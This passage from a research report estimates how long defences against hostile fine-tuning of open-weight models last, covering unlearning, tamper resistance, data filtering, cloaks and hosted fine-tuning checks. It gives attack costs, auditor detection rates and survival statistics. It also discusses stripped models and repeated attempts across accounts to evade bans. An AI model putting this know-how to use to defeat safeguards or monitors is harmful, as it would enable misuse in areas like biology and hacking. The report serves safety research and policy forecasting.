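The same result therefore looks very different when measured in steps and in dollars. If an attacker needs 30 steps to undo unlearning and 10,000 to challenge a filter, the filter is over 300 times as durable. But if 10,000 steps cost $50, then 30 similar steps cost about 15 cents, so filtering raised the cost of an attack by less than $50. A 300-fold increase would matter much more if the attack had cost $10,000 to begin with.

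### What the price leaves out

These prices don't include the cost of finding and preparing suitable data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. For other kinds of knowledge, the data could be the more expensive part. Unpublished laboratory know-how, for example, is harder to collect than scientific papers.

The protein experiments suggest that controlling data could help. When the team filtered out only some families of virus, a medium-sized model generally stayed worse on those families and didn't make up the gap by learning from related ones. If attackers also couldn't get the missing data, recovery might cost much more than $79. But this would work only for data that isn't already public.

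The price also leaves out the skill needed to fine-tune a model, which some would-be misusers currently lack, according to Maiwald and colleagues. That obstacle may not last, since GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove the safeguards from biological models.

### Does a larger model cost more to undo?

All these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, so it matters how the amount of training needed for recovery changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining budget to recover, but Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of pretraining tokens needed grew with size.

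Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams trained their models. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, as developers usually do to use computing power efficiently, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens. If recovery takes the same number of tokens at every model size, then as models grow, that number falls as a share of the training text in the first design and stays level in the second.

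Glarou and Jaggi's results show how this can happen. They also trained larger models on more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. From their smallest model to their largest, pretraining text grew about ninefold, while the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell from 130,000 to 100,000. That number therefore fell by more than 90% as a share of pretraining text. But each token takes about nine times as much compute in the larger model, so the total compute an attacker needs still rose about sevenfold.

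The protein models differ in that recovery took more tokens as well as more computing per token. Larger models learned faster from each step of fine-tuning, but filtering had also left them further behind their unfiltered versions, and the second effect was stronger. The evidence for this is clearest among the smaller models. The 650-million-parameter model took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs to recover, and each token requires 4.1 times as much computing in the 3-billion-parameter model. Dividing the larger model's 14 to 24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, which overlaps with the smaller model's range, so the two may have needed about the same number of tokens.

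The two teams also studied different kinds of model and different subjects, and Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once. Still, an attacker's bill depends on the total computing used, not on its size as a fraction of the original pretraining. In both the protein and medical-text experiments, filtering took more total computing to undo in larger models. Nobody has shown how far this trend continues. Retraining a model with hundreds of billions of parameters might cost thousands of dollars, or a cheaper kind of attack might work just as well.

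### Release and defeat dates

| Defence | First published | First public defeat | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | March 2024 | September 2024, though its developers had already reported the weakness | 6 at most |
| Filtering of Evo 2's training data | February 2025 | October 2025, but only in part | About 8 |
| Document filtering in 6.9-billion-parameter language models | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 |
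| Token filtering | January 2026 | November 2026, though its developers had measured recovery themselves | 10 at most |
| Suppression during pretraining | November 2026 | November 2026, by its own developers | 0 |

Filtering has lasted only slightly longer in calendar time than TAR and RepNoise, which were publicly defeated after about four and seven months, respectively. Its advantage is that it withstands more fine-tuning. The defeats of token filtering and suppression involved small models and medical knowledge, so they show that these methods can fail, but not how much fine-tuning it would take to undo them in a model worth misusing.

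Openness probably shortened some of these intervals. *Deep Ignorance* released its filtered models with a matching unfiltered model, so anyone could measure how much knowledge an attack restored. Large developers rarely allow this comparison. According to *Deep Ignorance*, several had mentioned filtering their pretraining data by August 2025, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Without those details or an unfiltered model for comparison, outsiders can hardly test such a filter.

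## Does the malware record explain how fine-tuning defences have fared?

The malware record helps explain why defences against hostile fine-tuning have not lasted long, but it is much less helpful in explaining why some outlasted others. Cloaking, tamper resistance, unlearning and filtering lack nearly all of the features that longer-lasting malware defences tended to have. Hosted fine-tuning, where a customer uploads training examples and the developer trains the model on its own servers, has more of them and so provides a useful contrast. The customer can use the trained model but never receives its weights.

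In the table, "yes" means that a defence has the feature, which should help it last.

| Feature | Cloaking | Tamper resistance | Unlearning | Filtering | Hosted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows updates after release | Not for copies already saved | No | No | No | Yes |
| Prevents private testing | No | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Keys on something the attack needs | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
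| Makes each attempt costly | No | Slightly | No | Slightly | Little money, but perhaps an account |
| Exposes an attacker who fails | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the provider keeps records |
| Closes a route altogether | No | No | No | Partly | Only if the service shuts |
| Time to first public defeat | 5–20 months for most tools | 4–7 months where dates are exact | 6 months at most | Up to about 10 months | 5 months at most for the first safeguards |

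These features alone would suggest that cloaks fail soonest, because a cloak depends on how particular image models process a picture, and an imitator can use a different model. Cloaks did fail, but most lasted longer than the tamper-resistant models TAR and RepNoise. The features affect how easy a defence is to beat, but the date of its first public defeat also depends on when somebody competent tries. Glaze, for example, lasted 15 months, even though the methods that beat it used only software available when it was released.

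Tamper resistance partly targets something the attack needs, because harmful fine-tuning requires training and these defences interfere with training. This has helped very little. A polymorphic virus had to unscramble itself, but an attacker with a model's weights can train it in many ways, and defences like TAR withstand only some of them. Targeting something the attack needs seems to help only when the attacker can't meet that need in another way.

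Of the defences against hostile fine-tuning, unlearning fits the malware record best. An unlearned model often still contains the knowledge it was meant to lose, behind a mechanism that scrambles it. Encrypted viruses hid their code in a similar way, although there the attacker did the hiding. This stopped protecting viruses once antivirus vendors had emulators. A developer who hides knowledge in published weights likewise faces opponents who can run and alter the model as often as they like.

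Filtering is the only one of the four defences that fully targets something the attack needs, since an attacker can't uncover knowledge the model never learned. As expected, it has withstood far more fine-tuning than unlearning has, in some tests thousands of steps compared with a few dozen. But it is a weaker barrier than Microsoft's macro block. Attackers could not reprogram other people's copies of Office to bring macros back, whereas anyone with the weights can teach a model the missing material, so far for tens of dollars. The first public defeats of filtering also came roughly as soon as those of the other defences.

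This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. None of the four defences receives updates, prevents private testing or exposes attackers who fail, so comparing them can't show how much those features matter. The scores are also judgements made with hindsight, and someone who didn't know the outcomes might have rated tamper resistance more highly.

### Fine-tuning on a developer's own servers

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of its GPT-3.5 model to customers in August 2023, and by April 2024 thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. The early safeguards did badly. A policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reports that researchers overrode many of a model's guardrails through this service for $0.20. Training data that the moderation tools did not flag could also weaken the safeguards.

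OpenAI and Microsoft have published descriptions of their checks. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers models of the GPT-4 generation, describes an automatic scan of the customer's data before training and simulated conversations with the finished model before release. Microsoft stops a job that fails at either stage, and customers can't change the thresholds. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harmful content in which the company tests each finished model. OpenAI blocks a model that fails too many tests in any category.

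Both companies tell the customer which categories caused the failure. Honest customers need this information to fix their data, but it also gives attackers feedback. Microsoft doesn't charge for a run that fails its checks, so a failed attack costs little. The evaluation process stores only the verdict, not the training data, which protects customers' privacy but leaves less evidence of an attack.

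Still, an attacker can't test an attack in advance as reliably as with downloaded weights. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer complained that OpenAI's public moderation tool had passed every example in a file that the fine-tuning service then refused. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another reported that a dataset that had once passed the checks now failed them, and a reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to fix the problem. These are single complaints, possibly about false alarms, but they illustrate that a provider can change its checks without customers installing anything.

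Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured how much a more thorough check could catch. They used OpenAI's service to run five harmless jobs and eight published attacks on hosted fine-tuning. The training examples in the attacks looked harmless individually, and basic screening of the data missed all eight attacks.

The team then had a language model act as an auditor, with access to the training data and to the model before and after fine-tuning. It audited each job 20 times and gave a risk score each time. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of the audits of harmless jobs, it caught 56.2% of the hostile ones, or 90 out of 160. It caught 19.4% when it could only run a standard set of harmful questions, and 23.1% when it could only read the training data. Extra tools did not always help, since with no false alarms allowed, the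 auditor caught 6.2% with all its tools and 45.3% with a smaller set.

Even a 1% false alarm rate would be a burden for a busy service. Suppose customers submit 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are hostile. The auditor would catch about 56 of the hostile jobs and wrongly flag 999 harmless ones, so only one flagged job in 19 would be hostile. Some of the false alarms would be useful, because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and the auditor sometimes detected this.

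Banning users makes repeated attempts harder. A single attempt has about a 44% chance of getting past this auditor, so someone who could open three accounts would have an 82% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. A ban's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on how well the provider checks its customers' identities.

Researchers have also tried to make the training process safer. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that existing defences for hosted services collapse when fine-tuning continues, much as the defences in published weights do. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) proposes that the provider add its own safety objectives to every training job. The provider does not have to identify harmful examples, and the method is meant to work even if the customer's whole dataset is harmful. Someone training downloaded weights could leave this step out. Hossain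 and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce any defence applied during or after fine-tuning. A hosting provider also decides how long training runs, so the attacker doesn't fully control the attack budget.

A hosted model that gets past the checks also stops working when the provider retires it, whereas copies of open weights have no end date. Under OpenAI's published retirement schedule, fine-tuned versions shut down along with the model they come from. The April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 is due to shut down on 14 January 2027, so a hostile version of it could normally have worked for at most 21 months.

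OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers will be unable to create fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI gave no reason in the schedule, so the closure is not evidence of a safety motive. The effect on attackers is similar to that of the macro block, because once the service closes they cannot submit a dataset to it, however well disguised.

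Attackers who can't fine-tune a leading hosted model can again switch to an open-weight one. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing centre CAISI, found that this open-weight model was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. Switching therefore sets an attacker back by roughly half a year of progress.

The published results don't show that hosted safeguards have held up better than the others. More than two years after OpenAI launched its fine-tuning service, all eight attacks in the auditing study got past its existing checks. Hosted fine-tuning differs mainly in that the provider can repair its checks and withdraw a bad model after an attack, though outsiders rarely learn how well this works.

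### Malware defenders can see more and change more

Malware has to run on a victim's machine, where a scanner can examine it, but fine-tuning can take place entirely on the attacker's own computer. This suggests that defences in published weights should do worse than scanners. Malware authors also develop their programs in private, as the customers of Scan4You did, but they eventually have to expose the result to defenders, whereas a person who fine-tunes a model may never have to.

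Someone else, such as a company whose network the attacker tries to enter, may still be able to stop an attack that uses the model's output. A commentary on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, argues that governments should prepare for everyone having a very capable model on their desk and concentrate on tightening security in government and private systems. This is sensible advice for hacking, but it helps less when someone asks a model how to make a weapon, because they can use the answer without getting past a defended computer. It also doesn't make the original safeguard last longer.

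Antivirus vendors can also update their products, so the life of a single rule, such as a signature, is a better guide to how long defences in published weights will last than the life of antivirus software as a whole. Even that guide may be too optimistic, because nobody in the studies of ageing detectors was trying to evade them.

A developer can partly make up for the lack of updates by putting a better defence into its next model. People who want the latest abilities would then have to get past the latest defence, much as an imitator who wants an artist's newest style has to work from recently cloaked pictures. But this works only if other developers don't release an equally capable model with weaker protection. The older model also remains just as dangerous, even if fewer people want it.

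### Money, volume and the market for stripped models

Malware is a business that produces an enormous number of new files, so it could be too pessimistic a guide if few people want to undo safeguards on AI models. But the number of malicious files is high partly because scanners keep recognising old ones, which forces malware authors to make more. A stripped model (one whose safeguards have been removed) keeps working after a defender finds it, so one good copy can serve everyone who downloads it.

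People clearly want such copies. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, reports that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July were labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Michigan Public put the number made with one popular method at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a 2025 study of 8,608 model repositories, also found that the number of such models was growing. Casper had already counted about 7,000 in 2025 using a different definition, so these totals don't form a consistent series. They also measure uploads rather than use.

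Some suppliers hope to make money, such as Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup that Gizmodo says advertises AI which "doesn't say no". The startup's latest model is a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, without many of the usual safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that the weights were then released.

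Abliteration launched its version on Monday 31 August, judging by the date of a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). If Z.ai released the weights on schedule, the stripped version came out about three days later. The report says Abliteration's models still refuse to write sexual content about children or text about self-harm. It also says the US government's voluntary framework for safety checks before release does not cover open models.

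Profit isn't the only motive for removing safeguards. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a free tool for removing them, complained to the broadcaster NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that some security firms want unrestricted models for testing their clients' defences, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. It also says that Abliteration.ai's service had no robust identity checks. In Saxe's opinion, given in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, criminals could use privately run models to manage teams of hacking agents.

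This market mostly involves removing ordinary refusal training, which is easy to do. It isn't evidence that many people are trying to defeat tamper resistance or restore filtered knowledge. Most customers may not care about the narrow subjects that developers filter out. Someone who wants help with hacking or pornography, for example, has no reason to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biological viruses. There is therefore good evidence of a profit motive for removing refusals, but it is still uncertain whether one exists for defeating the stronger defences.

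Hosting sites could make models stripped of their safeguards harder to find. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or write malicious code, and in early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that other stripped models from the same uploader were still on the site in November. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told him that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that giving everyone finished copies was different. Takedowns might therefore stop some casual users without making the safeguards any harder to remove.

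### Laboratory defeats and actual harm

In both records, the date of first public defeat shows when a defence became beatable, not when misuse began, so the two are comparable on that point. A published way to defeat a safeguard doesn't show that anyone used it to cause harm. Similarly, the first polymorphic virus still caused very few infections five years after it appeared.

Laboratory tests can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers report several hundred at best. Ignoring laboratory defeats would mean relying more on the developers' figures.

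The evidence of actual misuse is mostly anecdotal. According to Michigan Public, several people on X said they had used stripped models to make pornography. A participant in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's guardrails, and another user recommended a tool for removing them. These accounts show interest and some use, but none establishes that a stripped model made a completed crime possible.

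Images provide a clearer example, because a fake nude picture can harm the person it depicts without any further technical step. An article in Transformer in June 2026 reported that Hugging Face was hosting "nudification" tools, which make such pictures, aimed at a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet and other senior American politicians. However, this doesn't show that a defence against fine-tuning had been in place, or that one would have stopped the tools' makers.

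The best evidence on hacking is about what models can do. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in September 2026 in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once Anthropic had removed its restrictions. The model could presumably help a criminal too, but the tests don't measure how many criminals have tried to use it. Developers can't see how people use downloaded models, so a low number of confirmed cases wouldn't be strong evidence that misuse is rare.

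### Other possible reference classes

Within AI research, defences against hostile fine-tuning most closely resemble defences against adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a model misclassify them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, report that even a simple version of the problem, in which the attacker may change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. Williams-King and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini, who suggested that giving attackers full access to the model may have made the problem too difficult. Attackers also have full access to models with open weights.

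Tamper resistance is most like these defences, and the comparison implies a shorter life than the malware record does. Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker can change both a supposedly "un-finetunable" model and its input. The defence is also harder to test, because an attacker can often change about 1,000 times as many dimensions in the weights as in the input. A faulty test is therefore more likely to make a weak defence look strong, and a defence that was never hard to beat may go a long time before anyone publicly defeats it.

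Cloaking reverses the roles, since the artist alters the input and the imitator tries to build a model that copes with it. Cloaks did not last, as they should have if fooling a model were always easier than protecting one. Moving second seems to be the greater advantage. Someone attacking an image classifier can study the finished defence before choosing an input, and someone imitating an artist can study the finished cloak before choosing a model.

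Copy protection for games also closely resembles tamper resistance. The publisher builds the protection into a product that customers run on their own machines, and one successful crack can be shared with everybody. Volckmann (2024), in *Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games*, estimated that an early crack cost a publisher about 20% of a game's revenue, while a crack after 12 weeks made almost no difference. This suggests that the protection is useful for weeks or months. That can be enough for a game, which earns much of its money soon after release, but a dangerous ability is still dangerous after three months.

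Cryptographic hash functions are a counterexample. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and it fails when someone can construct two different files with the same fingerprint. *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) presented such a pair 22 years after the standard was published in 1995, although other researchers had described a theoretical shortcut in 2005. Throughout that time, anyone could test SHA-1 in private, and nobody could update fingerprints already published. The six features drawn from malware would therefore not have predicted such a long life.

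SHA-1 lasted because its designers could make the attacker's work enormous. With a fingerprint of *n* bits, finding two inputs that share a fingerprint by trial and error takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts, or 2^80 for SHA-1's 160 bits. Doubling the fingerprint's length squares the number of attempts. Filtering is the nearest equivalent among the fine-tuning defences, because an attacker has to teach the model what it lacks. But filtering has no setting that increases this work so steeply, and undoing the best-known example cost about $50 in computing.

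## What forecast does the record support?

Nobody can yet reliably calculate how much work an attacker will need to break a defence against hostile fine-tuning, as designers can for a hash function, so a forecast has to start from how long earlier defences lasted. Among those with usable dates, the median time to a first public defeat is 8 to 11 months, depending on what counts as a defeat.

A reference class gives only a starting rate, which the forecaster then adjusts for how the new case differs. Someone planning a house extension, for example, could start from how late their neighbours' extensions ran, then adjust for how good their own builder is.

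The short history of fine-tuning defences is a better starting point for a forecast than the malware record, which is more useful for deciding how to adjust that forecast. The first technique for evading each new kind of malware scanner took a median of about two years to appear, so a forecaster using only the malware record would have expected fine-tuning defences to last at least twice as long as they did.

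### Counting defences that are still standing

Some defences have not yet been convincingly defeated in public. Leaving them out would make defences look too short-lived, because they may include the longest survivors, but treating them as permanent would be too optimistic. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use survival analysis, which counts each of these patients as having lived at least until then. Statisticians call such unfinished cases censored.

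The standard method is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958:

*S*(*t*) = product, over all defeat times *tᵢ* ≤ *t*, of (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*)

*S*(*t*) is the estimated share of defences that last longer than *t* months. At each time *tᵢ* when a defeat occurred, *dᵢ* is the number of defences defeated and *nᵢ* is the number undefeated and under observation just before *tᵢ*. A censored defence counts in *nᵢ* until its record ends.

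Twelve of the defences in the earlier sections have release dates that are exact to the month. This excludes several tamper-resistant models, such as Vaccine and Booster, whose dates are known only to the year. The calculation ignores defeats that developers reported themselves and uses a strict rule, under which outsiders must have largely undone the defence in a setting that matters for its purpose. Three of the twelve are then still standing in December 2026:

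- Suppression during pretraining, after 1 month, because no outsider has published a test of it.
- Token filtering, after 11 months, because the outside test used small models and medical text.
- The filtering of Evo 2's training data, after 22 months, because the tests recovered only part of the missing ability.

| Months since release | Defeated | Standing just before | Share surviving this step | Estimated share surviving so far |
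|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | TAR | 11 | 10/11 | 91% |
| 5 | LowKey | 10 | 9/10 | 82% |
| 6 | RMU, document filtering | 9 | 7/9 | 64% |
| 7 | RepNoise | 7 | 6/7 | 55% |
| 11 | Fawkes | 6 | 5/6 | 45% |
| 15 | Glaze | 4 | 3/4 | 34% |
| 20 | Nightshade | 3 | 2/3 | 23% |
| 28 | Unlearnable examples | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

Each percentage is the previous one multiplied by the share of defences that survived the new step. Between months 11 and 15, the number of defences still being tracked falls from six to four because Fawkes was defeated and the record for token filtering ended. The estimated survival rate first drops below half at 11 months, which is the median survival time. It is 45% at one year and 23% at two.

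If we count the partial defeat of Evo 2's filter and the small-scale defeat of token filtering as defeats, the median survival time falls to 8 months. The estimated chance that a defence survives is then 27% at one year and 9% at two.

Under the looser rule, the six externally tested defences in published weights lasted 4 to 10 months, with a median between 6 and 7, compared with 5 to 28 months for the five cloaks.

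### How far can twelve cases be trusted?

With so few cases, these percentages are very uncertain. Under the looser rule, three of eleven defences lasted more than a year. A standard 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 6% to 61%.

The same caution applies to the six defences in published weights, none of which lasted more than ten months. Even if each had a 39% chance of lasting longer, all six would fail within ten months about 5% of the time. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one success and two cases to the record. The estimated chance that the next such defence lasts more than ten months is then (0 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 12.5%.

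The eleven defeats are also not fully independent, because they come from only nine publications. One study defeated both Fawkes and LowKey, and another defeated both TAR and RepNoise. If one research group had been slower or less skilled, the median could have changed noticeably.

Most of these defences are in the record because somebody broke them. Successful attacks are easier to publish than failed ones, so the record may omit defences that resisted serious attempts. That omission would make the estimates of how long defences last too low.

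Untested defences have the opposite effect, because they look durable without having passed a test. The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that a censored case faces the same future risk as the cases still under observation, but a defence that nobody tests cannot be publicly defeated. Suppose outsiders test half of all new defences in their first year and defeat 90% of those they test. After a year, 55% of the defences would be undefeated, but only one in eleven of these would have passed a test.

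It is therefore better to forecast separately how soon somebody competent will test a defence and whether the defence will pass. Nearly every defence in the table failed its first thorough outside test, so most of the variation probably comes from how long it took for someone to run that test. The closest thing to an exception is VAA on the Zephyr model, but the model lost much of its capability.

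Publication dates also overstate how long a defence was hard to beat, as they did for Glaze, because a team may need months to write up a result. If developers' own reports of weaknesses counted, three of the six lifetimes for defences in published weights (RMU, TAR and token filtering) would fall to about zero. The 28 months for unlearnable examples is also an upper limit.

### Cheaper computing and AI agents

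Past lifetimes are a good guide only if the conditions that produced them continue. Computing is getting cheaper, but this makes little difference to most attacks because they are already affordable. At the faster rate in the forum essay on tamper resistance, where costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, a filter that costs $50 to undo today would cost about $12 in a year. Hardly anyone willing to spend $12 would be put off by $50. Falling costs matter for defences that are expensive to beat, but no published defence has been shown to be that expensive.

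AI agents could change the forecast more, because they can replace skilled labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's own agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

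Testing a defence mostly involves doing training runs and checking the results, which is close to what these agents do best. Outsiders should therefore be able to test more defences, and sooner after release. Developers can use the same agents to find weaknesses before release, so released defences may be stronger. But an outsider still needs only one working attack, so earlier testing by outsiders seems likely to matter more than any gain in strength.

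The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, shares GovAI's concern about misuse. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents may help users restore abilities that developers filtered out or withheld. A defence would then stop fewer would-be misusers, regardless of when it was first publicly defeated.

Someone who wants a withheld ability might not need to undo a safeguard if an agent could build a new tool with that ability. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested this with three published biological AI tools. They gave each agent training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing a tool. The agent then had 12 hours and one graphics processor to build its own version, without internet access. The team scored each version as a percentage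 of the original tool's score on one measure.

All four agents roughly matched the simplest tool, which designs molecules. For the second tool, which designs protein sequences, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% with the full paper and 101% with only the abstract. The best attempt by Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reached 97.7%. The average cost per attempt was about $13 to $31, depending on the tool.

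No agent clearly rebuilt the third and most complex tool, which generates protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but only by returning stored copies of known structures. Claude Opus 5's best attempts scored about 60%, and their designs lacked a common structural feature that nearly all of the original tool's designs had.

These results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning defences. The agents had suitable training data, which an attacker might not. Two of the tools were public, and the team found moderate evidence that some agents remembered material about them. A score above 100% on one measure also doesn't mean that the agent built a better tool. Still, agents given only the abstract closely matched the original in several cases, so keeping the details of a simple tool private may not delay imitators for long. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools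 from a paper?* (2026) expects agents to get better at rebuilding such tools.

### How long is long enough?

A temporary defence is enough if its purpose is to give other people time to prepare. For hacking, the time available depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

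The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. A long run on the 32-step network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model.

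AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. The result also doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large improvements that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Other estimates are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites a gap of four to eight months in general ability, and the second update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) put it at less than a year. A study by Lyptus Research found a 5.7-month gap in hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The study measured ability by how long the tasks a model could complete would take a person, and found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Because the gap equals one doubling,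 open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

A company with a new closed model can warn the people who maintain vulnerable software, who then have a few months to fix it before anyone can download a model of similar ability. A safeguard in that open model could give them longer. All six defences in published weights lasted at least four months before someone publicly defeated them, but only two lasted more than seven. At best, a typical defence might therefore have roughly doubled the maintainers' time.

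The real extension is probably much shorter. An attacker with $50 doesn't have to wait for a published test, and a safeguard in one open model is of little use once another company releases an equally capable model without it. A few months' delay would also help less against biological weapons than against hacking. Software companies can release a fix within weeks, but improving the world's defences against epidemics probably takes years. A defence that covered those years would have to last several times longer than any in the record.

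### Releasing a model without relying on its safeguards

OpenAI avoided the question of how long defences would last when it released gpt-oss. It assumed that someone outside the company would eventually fine-tune the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published on 5 August 2025, describes how the company did this itself before release and compared the results with other models.

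The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" capability level in the company's safety framework. It might have increased biological abilities slightly compared with other open-weight models, but not substantially. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights. If a model is acceptable even after harmful fine-tuning, it matters much less how long its safeguards last.

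This approach is temporary too. The test shows what OpenAI's staff could get the model to do in August 2025, and somebody with better methods might later get more out of the same weights. The approach also allows release only while models are weak enough to pass. If a more capable model fails, its developer has to keep the weights private or rely on a safeguard after all.

According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited one such defence, filtering, as a justification for releasing weights. Unlike the gpt-oss argument, this one depends on how hard the filtering is to undo.

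### What have experts forecast?

Published expert forecasts are mostly about the risk of misuse, not how long a safeguard in open weights will last. The experts surveyed for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* expected a package of countermeasures to cancel most of the extra epidemic risk they attributed to AI.

But that package avoids the problem of open weights. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts had to assume that leading models would have closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaks, and that companies selling synthetic DNA would screen their orders. Their optimism therefore can't support a forecast that safeguards in published weights will hold. The institute also chose its experts for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity (59% had expertise in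 both, according to its memo on the study), which would not necessarily help them judge how well a model resists fine-tuning.

The experts and generalist forecasters in the survey expected the abilities in question to arrive in 2030 at the earliest, but *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that AI already had some of them when the results came out. If people make the same mistake about research agents, they will overestimate how long defences will last.

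There is little reason to trust subject experts more than people with strong forecasting records, or the reverse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* looked at 38 questions that 169 people had answered in 2022 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents a similar view of open weights without assigning probabilities. According to IISD's summary, *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the report finds that safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations, and that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace.

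### Forecasts for defences released in 2027

The probabilities in this table are this report's own judgements. They are based on the record above and on the assumption that AI agents will roughly halve the wait for a competent test. They apply to a defence released in 2027 that at least one capable outside team tests within a year. A defeat means a published result showing that the defence was largely undone for at most $10,000 in computing, without ruining what the attacker wants. The limit for cloaks is $100, because many imitators are hobbyists.

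| New defence | Time to first public defeat (80% range) | Chance of lasting 12 months | Chance of lasting 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image cloak | 1–20 months | 20% | 3% |
| Tamper resistance | 1–12 months | 10% | 2% |
| Unlearning | 1–9 months | 5% | 1% |
| Data filtering, model of up to 10 billion parameters | 2–15 months | 15% | 3% |
| Data filtering, model of over 100 billion parameters | 3–48 months | 45% | 15% |

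Three of the five cloaks in the record lasted more than a year. The 20% estimate is much lower, mainly because ordinary image-generation models have recently succeeded at removing cloaks. The estimate should rise if outsiders find that a cloak still works against several image models released after it, and fall if common image-editing programs begin to remove cloaks as a side effect of ordinary use.

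For tamper resistance, the estimate is slightly below the 12.5% from the rule of succession, because the broad re-tests in 2026 defeated many more defences than the two with exact dates, and there is now a proof that one whole approach has a general weakness. The estimate could change if two independent teams repeatedly attacked the same model, with a free choice of method, and failed to make it both harmful and capable for $10,000. The defence would have to succeed on more than one model, because VAA performed very differently on Zephyr than on the others.

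Unlearning gets the lowest estimate because many tests have found the supposedly removed knowledge still in the model. The best reason to raise it would be an unlearned model that did no better than guessing on the held-out facts in Deeb and Roger's test and still performed normally on other subjects. The method's chance of lasting a year should then be closer to filtering's.

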